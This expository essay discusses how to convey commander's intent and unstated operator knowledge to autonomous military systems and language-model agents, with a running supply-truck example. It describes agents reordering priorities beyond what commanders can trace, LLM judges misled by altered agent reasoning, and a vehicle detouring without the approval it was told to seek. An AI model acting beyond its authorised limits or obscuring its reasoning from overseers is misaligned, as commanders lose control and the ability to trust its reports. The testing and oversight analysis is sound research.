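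Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, had already argued in 1958 that cases that seem clear can be open to doubt too. Suppose local people want to put a working army truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it isn't obvious that the rule was meant to keep it out. If Fuller is right, sharper definitions will not be enough, because a reader also needs to know what the rule is for. Hart could reply that such cases are rare and that a rule which settles most cases is worth having. Both points seem fair, so a programme can write rules for the ordinary cases but would be wrong to treat any case as closed.

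McCarthy's qualification problem concerns facts. A person can cross a river in a rowing boat if the boat has oars. But the oars must also be unbroken, the boat must not leak, and many other conditions must hold that nobody would think to mention. In ordinary logic, adding a premise never cancels a conclusion, so if K, S ⊢ R holds, it still holds after somebody adds "the boat leaks" to K. The writer must therefore include every condition at the start, or the conclusion may be false.

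In a 1980 paper, McCarthy proposed a form of reasoning called circumscription, in which a machine assumes that nothing is abnormal unless it has evidence to the contrary. For example, it concludes that a boat will cross a river, but withdraws that conclusion if it learns of a leak. SLEEC's "unless" works similarly, and people reason in much the same way. The writer doesn't have to list every possible fault in advance, but someone still has to tell the machine that a leak can stop the boat, and the machine still has to detect the leak.

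In Zave and Jackson's terms, the qualification problem is a gap in K, the statements about the world, and open texture is a gap in R, the requirement itself. Better sensors and more engineering knowledge can narrow the gap in K, but the gap in R narrows only when someone with authority decides another case, as a judge does.

Priorities help when conditions can combine in too many ways to write a rule for each. Twenty yes-or-no conditions have 1,048,576 combinations, but ranking twenty rules takes at most 190 comparisons between pairs, which a committee could finish in a week or two. A ranking can't weigh something that nobody has written down as a rule, so if none of the truck's rules mentions funerals, the ranking can't account for them.

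A default action handles some of the remaining cases. When no rule fits, the machine does something tolerable, usually stopping. But a stopped truck is an easy target and a stopped ship drifts, so the default needs exceptions too. The MASS Code has a similar problem. A ship that leaves the conditions it was approved for should enter a predefined "fallback state", but no single state suits every failure, so several may be needed. If the ship departs from the fallback state too, contingency plans take over. IMO also recommends an alert for when a ship should enter a fallback state but cannot, since a person then has to resolve the problem.

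Even a good default helps only when the machine can detect that it is in a situation its rules were not written for. A ship can compare the wind speed with its approved maximum, but the robot beside the unconscious person has no comparable check. The person is on the floor and the robot has received no assent, which meets both conditions of a written rule, so nothing triggers the default.

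## Stating a commander's intent for a machine

Armed forces use mission command to prepare people for situations that no rule covers. Commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and subordinates choose how. If the plan stops making sense, they change it without waiting for new orders, as long as they still serve the commander's purpose.

According to Ryan's US Army monograph *Initiative and Intent*, this kind of initiative became more important from the 18th century, when armies spread out and moved so fast that commanders had to delegate decisions. Before Trafalgar, Nelson told his captains that if they could not see or understand his signals, none of them could do very wrong by placing his ship alongside an enemy's. IDA argues that his victory depended on this delegation. The Prussian army later developed the practice under the name *Auftragstaktik*, and most Western forces now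 say they follow it, though they apply it differently.

An uncrewed vehicle that loses its radio link is in much the same position as Nelson's captains. The Marine Corps Association's *Simple Orders in Complex Warfare* argues that commanders' need to state their intent clearly grows as communications become more likely to fail. In Zave and Jackson's terms, a commander using mission command gives the subordinate the requirement (R) and leaves the means of meeting it (S) largely open. The subordinate has to know enough about the world to work out S from R.

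### What a driver adds to a short order

In US joint doctrine, a commander's intent covers the operation's purpose, its objectives and the military end state. The US Army's version lists an expanded purpose, the end state and key tasks, which are what the force as a whole must do to reach that end state. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Australian doctrine from 2024, the intent covers purpose, method and end state.

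Writers can easily put too much into the method. One US brigade commander at the National Training Center, where the Army holds large exercises, took pride in an intent statement that consisted mostly of instructions to each unit. Any unit that did not complete its listed tasks would have failed to achieve his intent, so units had little room to adapt.

A major might give the crew of the army supply truck this order:

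> Deliver the blood and surgical stores to the field hospital by 18.00, so that it can treat casualties from tonight's river crossing. Take the coast road and stay off the bridge road, which the brigade needs. At the end, the hospital can operate all night and the truck is ready for another load.

At 16.30 the driver finds that a landslide has closed the coast road. The bridge road would get her there at 17.45, but the major told her to stay off it. An inland track would get her there at 19.30, an hour and a half late. The order doesn't specify whether she should arrive late or use the bridge road.

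She knows from the briefing that the crossing starts at 20.00 and that tanks will fill the bridge road from 17.00. She knows from training that the blood will keep in its cool boxes until midnight and that the hospital needs about half an hour to unpack. After a year of working for this major, she also knows that he sets deadlines early but means it when he tells people to stay off a road. She takes the inland track, radios the hospital and arrives half an hour before the crossing.

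The same order could call for the opposite choice if the facts were different. If the crossing started at 18.30 and the tanks moved at 19.00, a good driver would probably ask to use the bridge road. The timetable is in documents that a machine could read. The major could explain how he usually treats deadlines if somebody asked, but he is unlikely to think of explaining this when writing an order.

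### How often subordinates get it right

Human subordinates often misjudge what their commander wants. Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems*, studied this with US Army officers in a simulation. Company commanders worked from their battalion commander's order until something happened that the order did not cover. The researchers then compared each company commander's response with what the battalion commander had intended, and the two matched in only 34% of situations.

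The officers who matched their commander's intent began by working out where the friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to standard procedures and to the intent statement in the written order, and they recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting. A machine would need access to the same information and a way to contact those units.

A subordinate's decision can differ from the commander's and still be sound. If an event has three equally sound responses, and a commander and a subordinate each pick one at random, they will agree a third of the time. The result also comes from one simulation, and easier or harder events could produce a very different figure.

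Trained officers do not reliably carry out intent either, so it is not enough for a machine to catch up with them. A programme that uses officers as its standard should give them and the machine the same order and the same surprises, and record how much harm each mismatch would do. A machine that matched the commander's intent half the time would do so more often than the company commanders did, but nobody would want it if one in ten of its mismatches sent a truck into the path of the tanks.

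### Orders as fields in a form

One way to make orders readable by machines is to write them in a formal language instead of free text. The Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization (SISO), which develops standards for linking simulators, published one such language, the Coalition Battle Management Language (C-BML), in 2014. Its designers wanted headquarters software to send orders to simulated forces without people retyping them, and they wanted different countries' systems to read the orders the same way.

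Work on these languages breaks an order into who, what, where, when and why. The major's order would look roughly like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Who | Truck 12, on the orders of the supply company |
| What | Deliver medical stores |
| Where | From the port to the field hospital, by the coast road |
| When | Finish no later than 18.00 |
| Why | To enable the task "treat casualties" |

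The last field is the closest to intent. Ulrich Schade and Michael Hieb developed a grammar for such orders in which one task can point to another that it enables. If the army cancels the crossing, software can follow the pointer and report that the delivery may no longer be urgent. In 2007 they proposed extending the grammar to whole intent statements.

SISO's successor standard, C2SIM (2020), combines this work with a language for describing the starting positions in a simulation. It defines its terms in a shared ontology, a formal vocabulary that also specifies how the terms relate. Users can extend the core vocabulary for particular kinds of operation.

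These languages remove ambiguity about which truck, which hospital and which time zone, but they don't help much with the landslide. The "why" field records that the delivery enables treatment, but not how late the stores can arrive and still enable it. Someone would have to add when the casualties are due and how long unpacking takes. C2SIM can carry such facts, but only if its users realise that they matter and define fields for them.

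### Goals, limits and what to do when the radio fails

Hepworth and colleagues argue that militaries should command autonomous systems as they command people, by setting a purpose and limits instead of requiring constant supervision. Their example is a fictional battle in which an uncrewed ground vehicle takes an unconscious soldier to hospital.

The vehicle offers the commander three routes. The fastest crosses open ground, the second runs partly under trees, and the third is well hidden but steep and slow. The commander chooses the second and tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed. If its exposure to detection rises above normal limits, it must report immediately. If a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time, it must "notify me with a recommendation". The vehicle then repeats the mission, the route and the main constraints, as a human subordinate would in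 a back brief.

On the way, the vehicle raises more dust than expected, so it slows down to stay hidden. This adds 2 to 3%, which is within its limit. Then it meets a fallen tree, and the only workable detour adds 7%. It asks the commander for approval, but the message fails because the vehicle has no reception there. It takes the detour anyway. The commander hears about the detour when the vehicle is partway through it, and approves.

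Hepworth and colleagues present this as disciplined initiative, meaning independent action within the commander's intent. But their order leaves a lot out. It requires the vehicle to notify the commander but does not specify whether it must wait for an answer, or for how long. It also does not cover a failed link, so the vehicle falls back on behavior its designers built in. On a 40-minute journey, the detour's extra 2% comes to 48 seconds, and waiting for permission could easily have delayed the casualty longer. The same fallback would have been much harder to defend if the detour had added 40%, but the order does not distinguish between the two cases.

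The story illustrates a way of giving orders, but it can't show that a machine could follow them. Hepworth and colleagues nevertheless use it to revise Robert Bunker's 2020 assessment of whether commander's intent and mission orders could apply to machines, changing his answer on both from "yes and no" to "yes". They agree with him that mutual trust does not carry over, since a machine can't trust anyone. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet defined what it would mean for a machine to share an understanding, let alone measured it.

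Their approach does suggest a better encoding for the supply truck, with a goal, constraints, a limit on delay and a fallback.

| Part of the encoding | What the truck receives | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Stores at the hospital by 18.00 | The deadline has slack in it |
| Constraint | Stay off the bridge road | The reason is the tanks, which do not arrive until 17.00 |
| Priority | The road ban outranks the deadline | The major would reverse this if patients were already waiting |
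| Limit | Ask before accepting a delay of over 60 minutes | A short delay can matter more than a long one if it falls at the wrong time |
| Fallback | If nobody answers within 10 minutes, take the fastest permitted route | A driver might stop at a checkpoint and borrow a telephone |
| End state | Half a tank of fuel and no faults reported | "Ready for another load" may also mean going where the next load is |

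With these instructions the truck handles the landslide well. It calculates that the inland track will make it 90 minutes late, requests permission, receives no reply for 10 minutes and takes the track. But it succeeds only because somebody ranked the road ban above the deadline, a ranking that was missing from the original order.

A better goal would be "stores at the hospital at least 30 minutes before the crossing starts". If the army rescheduled the crossing, the truck could then recalculate its deadline instead of keeping to 18.00. But it would have to carry the time of an attack in its memory, and an enemy who captured the truck might read it. Commanders keep parts of a plan from human drivers for the same reason, so whoever encodes the intent cannot assume that the machine will always know the whole purpose.

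The back brief would also be more useful if the machine did more than repeat the order. It can repeat "stay off the bridge road" word for word and still have the wrong priority. The major may discover this before it leaves if he asks what it will do when the coast road closes. Interviewers ask experts the same kind of "what if" question.

### Directives written before departure

Some machines act too fast for anyone to advise them during an operation, and others work for so long, with so little happening, that nobody stays attentive. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes that commanders make the necessary decisions beforehand in an "advance control directive". Devitt adapts the idea from medicine's advance care directives, in which patients record which treatments they would accept or refuse if they became unable to decide.

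Before signing the document, a commander would work with the system in training, trials and simulations that run at a human pace. These would slow down a cyber defence that reacts in milliseconds so that the commander could examine each decision, and speed up a long undersea patrol to hold their attention. The commander would also need expert advice on what might happen and how likely it is. Devitt compares this with informed consent. A commander who signs after receiving only selected facts has not really made the decision and, in her view, cannot be morally responsible for it.

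A directive must also cover what the system will not do. Devitt asks whether an uncrewed vessel should help a stranded boat carrying Australian citizens if doing so would reveal its position. The supply truck might similarly come across a wounded civilian at the roadside. A crew would have to decide on the spot whether to help. Neither the major's order nor the encoding in the table mentions civilians, so the truck would drive past without anyone having decided that it should.

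Devitt acknowledges that the medical precedent is not encouraging. Citing Morrison (2020), she reports extensive evidence that advance care directives do not lead to the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and even long conversations rarely cover the situation that eventually arises. Devitt replies that people can restrict a machine to functions for which planning is possible, and that a machine will not change its mind about what it agreed to.

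The restriction helps, but the machine's constancy doesn't solve the problem, because directives also fail when circumstances change. Devitt also gives the example of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster. She concludes that autonomous systems need to be agile, yet she also expects them not to deviate from the actions a commander has authorised. Both can be true only if the directive authorises a wide enough range of actions, but a wider range makes it harder for the commander to foresee what they are authorising.

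A workable directive for the truck could cover perhaps a dozen disruptions, such as a closed road, a lost link, a breakdown, a crowd or a casualty on the route. It would specify what the truck may do in each case and who is responsible for it. The major could write most of it once and reuse it, adding only the purpose, route and times for each journey. Any other disruption would still need a default response or a person to decide.

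### Letting the machine interpret the order

A language-model agent, an AI system that uses a large language model to carry out multi-step tasks with software tools, might not need any of these encodings. If it had read the brigade's plan, it might infer that the 18.00 deadline was set because of a crossing at 20.00 and that the road ban was about tanks. The US military is interested in this ability. In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US armed forces, announced a $100 million prize for software that lets commanders direct groups of autonomous vehicles in "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" instead of through menus or programming.

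Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo and the University of Iowa, agrees that such agents would be useful but considers some of their uses unacceptable. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic, 2026) discusses agents that combine battlefield data and manage operations in which people may be killed. If a commander says that one of several trucks may hold a hostage and asks which one, an agent can take up this goal at once, direct sensors towards the trucks and compare conflicting reports. Older systems needed their goals programmed in advance.

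The agent makes decisions that people used to make, such as when it has enough evidence and when to ask a person. Even if there is a written rule about when to ask, a language model may be interpreting it. The agent also breaks the commander's goal into smaller ones and reorders them as the situation changes, so it is working from its own version of the intent. Because it remembers earlier events, it can respond differently to two situations that look identical to an observer, who then can't tell whether the agent knew something or made a mistake.

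Most policy proposals demand human judgement over the use of force, and Davidovic concludes that these agents cannot meet that demand. She thinks human judgement should at least be part of the explanation for an outcome, and that a person approving the final strike isn't enough. She compares that person to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer left the man's alibi out of the file. The officer's choice of evidence is the main explanation for the mistake. She also doubts that people could supervise such an agent in real time without relying on another AI system, which would do some interpreting of its own.

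Davidovic's objection doesn't depend on agents being worse than people at following intent. Mission command has always delegated interpretation and initiative to subordinates, but a human company commander who misreads an order has still exercised human judgement. She could still object to an agent that matched its commander's wishes 90% of the time, even though it would do far better than the officers in the simulation.

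Hepworth and colleagues would answer that the commander sets the purpose and the limits, and that responsibility belongs to a military unit that has trained with the machine and certified it. This answer is more convincing when the commander's intent explains most of what the machine does. The major's purpose and his road ban explain nearly everything about why the truck arrives at 19.30 by the inland track, but an instruction to "protect the crossing" explains very little about why an agent targets one building out of hundreds. Davidovic limits her claim to lethal uses, and it is much weaker for deliveries.

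The two sides disagree less about design than about principle. Davidovic wants to keep language models from interpreting some parts of an agent's control software, and those parts could include the limits that Hepworth and colleagues describe. An agent could read the major's order and draft the goal, constraints and fallback for him to correct. Ordinary software would then enforce the 60-minute limit, however the agent interpreted the order. This is less flexible, since the software would enforce the limit even if the major had set it badly.

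### Telling initiative from a misunderstanding

In June 2026, the US Department of War announced Agent Network, a system whose agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. The department has promised rigorous testing. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, August 2026) examines what testing could establish about such systems.

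In one scenario, an agent reorders priorities across several levels of command during a campaign. It may be responding to new intelligence, as the commander would want, or it may have misread the commander's intent, and the resulting orders look the same in both cases. Lower units then change their own tasks in response, and the commander can no longer tell which assumptions are behind the new priorities.

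Richard and colleagues collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly from the US, the UK and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen specialists, but did not test any agents. They identified eight assumptions behind the established methods, including that a system's objective stays fixed and that repeated trials sample a stable process. They argue that agents weaken all eight, so testers should gather evidence for ten narrower claims instead of one broad claim that a system is fit for use. The ten claims cover how well people can specify an agent's behaviour, whether the behaviour stays stable and what happens when agents work together.

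Several of the claims bear on intent. In the supply truck example, testers would vouch for the agent only on supply runs in stated conditions. They would also judge the whole journey, because a truck that took the bridge road and reached the hospital at 17.45 would pass any test that checked only the arrival time. Software would check risky actions against fixed rules before the agent could carry them out.

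Testers would run the same order many times from the same starting memory so they could tell a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation. Suppose the agent takes the inland track in 46 of 50 runs and the bridge road in four. Those four runs already matter because the major banned that road, and they also give testers a baseline. If the agent takes the bridge road in 12 of 50 runs a month later, chance is unlikely to explain the increase, and something the agent has stored since may have changed how it reads the order.

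Replaying a recorded run can help testers find out why an agent reordered its priorities. They save everything the agent received, then run the agent again with one item changed. If it still reorders its priorities without the new intelligence report, the report was probably not the reason. Testers need many replays because the agent's behavior varies between runs even when its inputs are the same. They can also reword the order. "Stay off the bridge road" and "do not use the bridge road" should produce the same journeys, and if they don't, the agent is responding to something other than the major's intent.

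Orders may also pass from one agent to another in ordinary language. If each handover preserved the intent 80% of the time, independently of the others, three handovers would preserve it 51% of the time. Richard and colleagues suggest deliberately altering messages between agents to see which handovers correct a distortion and which make it worse.

Most of these methods come from recent research, some of it on civilian software, and nobody has validated them for military command. They also need someone to judge whether each run served the commander's intent. Other language models could judge thousands of runs cheaply, but Richard and colleagues cite evidence that their verdicts shift when testers reword the judging instructions without changing the meaning. In another study they cite, changing an agent's stated reasoning but not its actions raised the judges' false-positive rates by up to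 90%. Richard and colleagues recommend using such judges to explore and sort results, not to certify a system.

Before seeing what the agent did, the commander who wrote the order should record the response they would want to each surprise. A panel of experienced officers is a weaker alternative, because Shattuck and Woods's result suggests that officers who have read an order often differ from the person who wrote it. The panel may therefore mark the agent against an intent that the commander never had.

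## Learning unstated knowledge from operators' behaviour

Interviews, numerical limits, ranked rules and machine-readable orders all require someone to put knowledge into words. An army could instead record its truck drivers for a year and have a computer learn from what they do. Nobody would have to define a funeral or decide how much emptier than usual a street must be to matter. The recordings might also capture habits the drivers have never noticed.

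### Copying the driver

In imitation learning, the data are pairs, each made up of a situation and what the operator did in it. The result is a policy, which takes any situation and returns an action. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, would work like this for the army supply truck:

1. Ten times a second, a recorder stores what the truck's cameras show, along with the positions of the steering wheel and pedals. A thousand hours of driving gives 36 million pairs.
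2. Engineers set up a neural network that takes in camera pictures and puts out wheel and pedal positions. At first its output is random.
3. A training program adjusts the network a little at a time, to shrink the average difference between its output and what the driver did.
4. The finished network drives the truck.

The trouble usually starts at step 4. The recordings come from good drivers, so they contain few examples of a truck drifting towards a ditch. When the network makes a small steering error, it enters a situation it has hardly any examples of and is likely to make a bigger error. Stéphane Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2011. The network drives, perhaps in a simulator, and an expert says what she would have done in each situation it reaches. Engineers add her answers to the data and retrain the network. This helps, but it takes up the expert's time, which the recordings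 were meant to save.

The network can also learn only from what the recorder stored. A driver who stops because she smells hot brakes will seem to have stopped for no reason, since cameras don't record smells. The driver who stopped short of the quiet village knew that Thursday was market day, but the network can't connect the stop to market day if the recording doesn't include the date. Engineers therefore need some idea of what drivers notice before deciding what to record, and will probably get it from interviews.

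### Working back to what the driver wants

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from similar recordings but produces a reward function, which scores each action in each situation by how much the operator values it. Planning software can then look for the actions with the highest total reward. The method also needs a model of the environment, with the available actions and their effects, and an assumption about how people choose actions based on what they want.

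Early versions searched for a reward under which the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. Many later ones assume that people choose with some noise, so that they usually take the better option but sometimes don't:

P(option) ∝ e^value

Suppose a driver can take a road past a school or make a detour. When the detour costs 10 minutes, she takes it on 19 trips out of 20. When it costs 20 minutes, she takes it half the time. Let s be the penalty for passing the school and m the penalty for each minute. Under the formula, the difference in value between two options is the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing one over the other, so

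s − 10m = ln 19 ≈ 2.94

s − 20m = ln 1 = 0

This gives about 0.29 for m and 5.9 for s, so passing the school is about as bad as a 20-minute delay. Software can apply this reward to roads the driver has never seen, and a commander can look at the 20-minute figure and object to it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives similar reasons for preferring a reward to a copied policy, namely that the machine may have to outperform people, work in new places or be open to inspection.

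Inverse reinforcement learning can turn an unstated habit into something close to a written rule. But an engineer chose to describe each road only by its travel time and the schools along it. If the driver was really avoiding a narrow bridge beside the school, the truck will still cross narrow bridges elsewhere.

### Evidence in the state of a room

People leave evidence of what they want even when nobody has recorded their behaviour. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, uses the state of a room when a robot arrives as data about what its occupant, Alice, wants. The method infers which rewards would make that state likely, given what Alice might have done beforehand. If the room contains only unbroken vases, she was probably taking care, because relatively few ways of behaving would have left them all whole. A basket of apples near an apple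 tree suggests that she wants apples picked, so the method can find tasks for the robot as well as things to leave alone.

Suppose a careless person would break a vase on 5% of trips across a room. The vase would survive 100 such trips only 0.6% of the time, so if Alice has crossed the room 100 times, an intact vase is strong evidence that she was careful. If she has crossed only once, an intact vase is almost no evidence, because it would have survived a careless person 95% of the time. The robot therefore needs a reasonable estimate of how long Alice has been there and how easily things break.

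An analyst could reason the same way about a depot. If every truck is parked facing the gate, the drivers probably value a quick exit, even if none of them thinks to mention it. Shah and colleagues tried their method on small proof-of-concept environments, but a depot has far more possible histories to consider.

Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, describe people's preferences about arranging a room explicitly, using four considerations:

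- whether an item fits naturally in a place
- whether people can easily reach the items they use often
- whether things that belong to the same task are together
- whether an item is where people would expect to find it

A planning program guided by preferences derived from the study's participants arranged a kitchen and a living room in ways close to the participants' own arrangements. A development programme could similarly use interviews to find out what matters to operators, and their behaviour to estimate how much each thing matters.

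### Telling goals from mistakes

The school example had a single answer because the driver was assumed to choose sensibly, apart from some noise. Without such an assumption, many rewards fit the same recordings. Suppose that fighter pilots in training always turn aside instead of firing when an opponent flies straight at them. Here are four possible explanations.

| What the pilot wants | How the pilot chooses | What a program with the same goal and better judgement would do |
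|---|---|---|
| To win without risking a collision | Sensibly | Turn aside |
| To win at any risk | Badly, because he underrates head-on shots | Attack head-on |
| Nothing | By reflex | Anything at all |
| To lose, preferably in a collision | Perversely, by always picking the worst option for his goals | Fly into its opponent |

All four predict exactly the same flying. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this happens in general. They write R for the reward, π for the policy and p for the planner, which is whatever turns a person's wants into actions. An explanation is a pair that satisfies

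p(R) = π

For any policy and any reward, some planner makes this equation true. A machine with no information about the planner therefore can't rule out any reward. Whatever it does, its loss under some possible reward will be at least half the worst possible loss.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the explanation, and they find that the principle doesn't help. Applying p to R gives the pilot's policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the policy itself. The explanation that he wants nothing and flies by reflex adds only a few characters to the policy, so it is about as short as an explanation can be. The perverse explanation is the sensible one with two minus signs added, so it is almost the same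 length.

The proof assumes that the observer already knows how the environment works and what the pilot would do in every situation, so more recordings would not change the result. It also assumes a reasonable programming language, in which an operation such as flipping a sign is short, because somebody could always invent a language in which the right explanation happened to be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann believe that the sensible explanation is longer than the reflex one, but they argue for this without proving it. They point out that a full account of a person's errors needs a lot of detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

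People reject the perverse pilot because they assume things about pilots that no amount of flight data can show, such as that most of them want to live. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. Engineers can build them in, and inverse reinforcement learning already works well on many well-specified problems. The possibility that a pilot underrates head-on shots is harder to dismiss, because experienced people do sometimes neglect a good tactic. It would be sensible to ask the pilot why he turns aside, but believing his answer also requires assuming that pilots know their own reasons.

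Plain imitation avoids this difficulty because engineers don't have to work out what the pilot wants. But the system copies the pilot's mistakes as well as his skill, and engineers face the same difficulty as soon as they try to make it better than the pilot.

### Head-on attacks

In August 2020 DARPA, a US defence research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight trials. Eight teams had entered programs to fly simulated aircraft in one-on-one dogfights. The winning program, from the company Heron Systems, then beat a graduate of the F-16 Weapons Instructor Course five fights to nil. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) reports that Heron's success depended on aggressive and very accurate gun attacks from the front. The human pilot, who flew in a virtual-reality headset, used tactics like those F-16 pilots learn. He survived the opening passes only in the last fight.

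The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation, reported that the program flew straight at its opponents while firing and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. It added that the Air Force and Navy would not allow this in their pilot-training contests. DeMay and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which hosted the trials, confirm the frontal attacks but don't mention a ban.

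Heron's program learned by reinforcement learning, or trial and error for a reward, so it shows what can happen when the data don't include operators' behaviour. DeMay and colleagues describe training their laboratory's own strongest opponent this way, without human input. Each new version fought a pool of its predecessors, and once it won often enough, a copy of it joined the pool. Such training doesn't discourage near misses unless the reward penalises them. Engineers can add rewards for behaviour that experts consider good, but DeMay and colleagues warn that this often encourages unintended behaviour and limits what the program can discover.

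Heron's program behaved like the second row of the table. Its goal was to win, and it made the head-on attacks that pilots are reluctant to make. Pilots may still be right to turn aside, because the programs had perfect information about both aircraft, which no real sensor provides, and faced no risk of a fatal collision. But a commander might want some of these attacks in a war, and then the training rule would be the wrong thing to copy. Whether to allow them can't be decided from the recordings or the simulator.

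Collisions became a real danger when DARPA moved to full-size aircraft. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) reports that in 2023, learned programs flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. According to a Department of Defense update quoted by DefenseScoop, the team trained and tested the programs for compliance with safety requirements, which included avoiding the ground and other aircraft, and with requirements the department called ethical, which included combat training rules, weapons engagement zones and clear avenues of fire.

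Colonel James Valpiani, commandant of the Air Force Test Pilot School, told reporters that the programs had not broken the training rules, which he said "codify the airmen's safety and ethical norms" (The Debrief). Safety pilots aboard could have disengaged the software but never had to during the dogfights (Air Force Research Laboratory, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*).

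The X-62A team didn't have to infer the training rules from recordings because human pilots already had them in writing. Valpiani told Defense One (2024) that engineers could load new software while the aircraft waited to take off and switch between versions in flight. When software changes that often, a team can't wait for years of experience to judge each version, but it can check every flight against a list of rules.

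The evidence for compliance comes from the people who ran the programme, who have classified the results of the dogfights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. The tests are meant to inform the uncrewed Collaborative Combat Aircraft. The Air Force then expected to field more than a thousand of them within ten years. They would also need tactics for real combat, where some training rules would presumably no longer apply.

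### Rules that never come into play

A pilot has a clear avenue of fire when nobody else is in the way of the shot. No program could have learned to wait for one in the AlphaDogfight simulator, because each fight involved only two aircraft. With no friendly aircraft ever behind the target, a program that would hold its fire to protect one would have scored the same as a program that would shoot anyway.

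Recordings of real operations have the same gap when a situation is rare. Suppose a supply truck finds a wounded person lying across the road on one mission in 10,000, and the army has recorded 2,000 missions. The chance that none of the recordings includes such an encounter is

(1 − 1/10,000)^2,000 ≈ 0.82

So there is an 82% chance that the network has no example to copy. The army would need about 30,000 missions for a 95% chance of recording at least one, and a single example wouldn't teach the network much. The network will still produce an action when it encounters the wounded person, and that action will show no sign of being less reliable than any other unless engineers have added a check for unfamiliar situations.

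Skilled operators widen the gap by staying out of trouble. If a driver always stops well short of crowds, the recordings won't show how she would get a truck out of the middle of one. A network that ends up there through its own mistake has no example to follow, so an army that records only its best drivers may collect the least evidence about how to recover from errors.

Different rules can also produce the same recorded behaviour. If every recorded funeral blocked the road, the truck may have learned to stop for blocked roads rather than for funerals. It will then drive past a funeral at full speed if a lane is free.

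An army can fill some of these gaps by staging rare events in a simulator. Ten drivers who each face 50 emergencies would give 500 examples in a few days. But somebody has to think of an emergency before anyone can stage it, so the army still needs the hazard analysis and "what if" questions that learning from recordings seemed to make unnecessary.

### Choosing whom to copy

Even complete recordings would not show which operator to follow. Suppose half the drivers pass a stalled car on the left and half on the right. A network trained to minimize its average error may steer between the two courses and hit the car. Engineers can avoid this by having the network choose one of the observed courses. The choice is harder when different values lead operators to act differently.

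Medics often disagree about triage, or which casualties to treat first, and the hardest cases may have no single right answer. In the Moment, a research programme that DARPA (2022) planned to run for three and a half years, studies these disagreements. Its researchers describe each medic by measurable attributes, such as how strongly the medic favours saving the most lives, and then test whether people are more willing to hand decisions to a system whose attributes match their own.

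In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) built 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes, including fairness, risk aversion and moral desert. They drew the attributes from earlier research and interviews with triage experts. Each scenario offers choices that reflect a high or low value of an attribute, and a language model can be told which value to aim for.

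*ALIGN*, a 2025 paper on steering models through their prompts, shows the effect in a scenario where a thief and a person who tried to stop him are both hurt. The baseline system treats the thief first because his injuries are worse. With a high target for moral desert, the system treats the other person first and explains that they have more "moral merit".

In *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) compared a system with a medic by turning each one's answers into a probability distribution. They had found that using a single target number produced scores in a narrow and often misleading range, even when the system's answers were designed to match. They measured the difference between the two distributions with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which, with base-2 logarithms, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for ones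 with no overlap.

As a simplified example, suppose that in 80% of scenarios a medic picks the option that saves the most lives. A system that picks it in 75% of scenarios has a divergence of 0.003 from the medic, and one that picks it in 20% has a divergence of 0.28.

Early results on trust were mixed. Participants saw a decision-maker's choices without knowing whether it was a person or a machine, then rated how much they trusted it and whether they would delegate to it. In a trial with 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics, closer alignment did not significantly predict trust. Cohn and colleagues thought that about 12 questions per attribute were too few and that participants lacked clear enough information about the casualties.

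For the next study, the researchers added a score for the severity of each casualty's injuries. Alignment now predicted trust and delegation for the attribute about saving the most lives, but not for patients' later quality of life. When the researchers recalculated the alignment scores with a new method, alignment predicted trust and delegation for both attributes. They developed that method after seeing the weak results, so the recalculated result needs a new trial before anyone relies on it.

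McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, tested 64 military medical staff on four attributes:

- merit focus, the weight given to a patient's moral responsibility for what happened
- affiliation focus, the weight given to a patient's ties to the medic's own unit
- personal safety, the weight medics give to their own safety
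- search or stay, the readiness to leave current patients and look for others

Participants who had to choose between an aligned system and the unadjusted baseline picked the aligned one 85% of the time. Alignment correlated only weakly with trust ratings (0.22 and 0.23), accounting for about 5% of the variation in trust. These results are compatible because even a slight preference can decide a forced choice. The 85% figure therefore doesn't establish that people would trust either system with a real casualty.

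British researchers later ran a similar trial at bases in Colchester and Brize Norton in October 2025. They measured participants' attributes on a desktop computer and then in virtual reality, and showed them an AI "medic" that either shared those attributes or didn't. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, a March 2026 announcement by the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), describes the design but gives no results.

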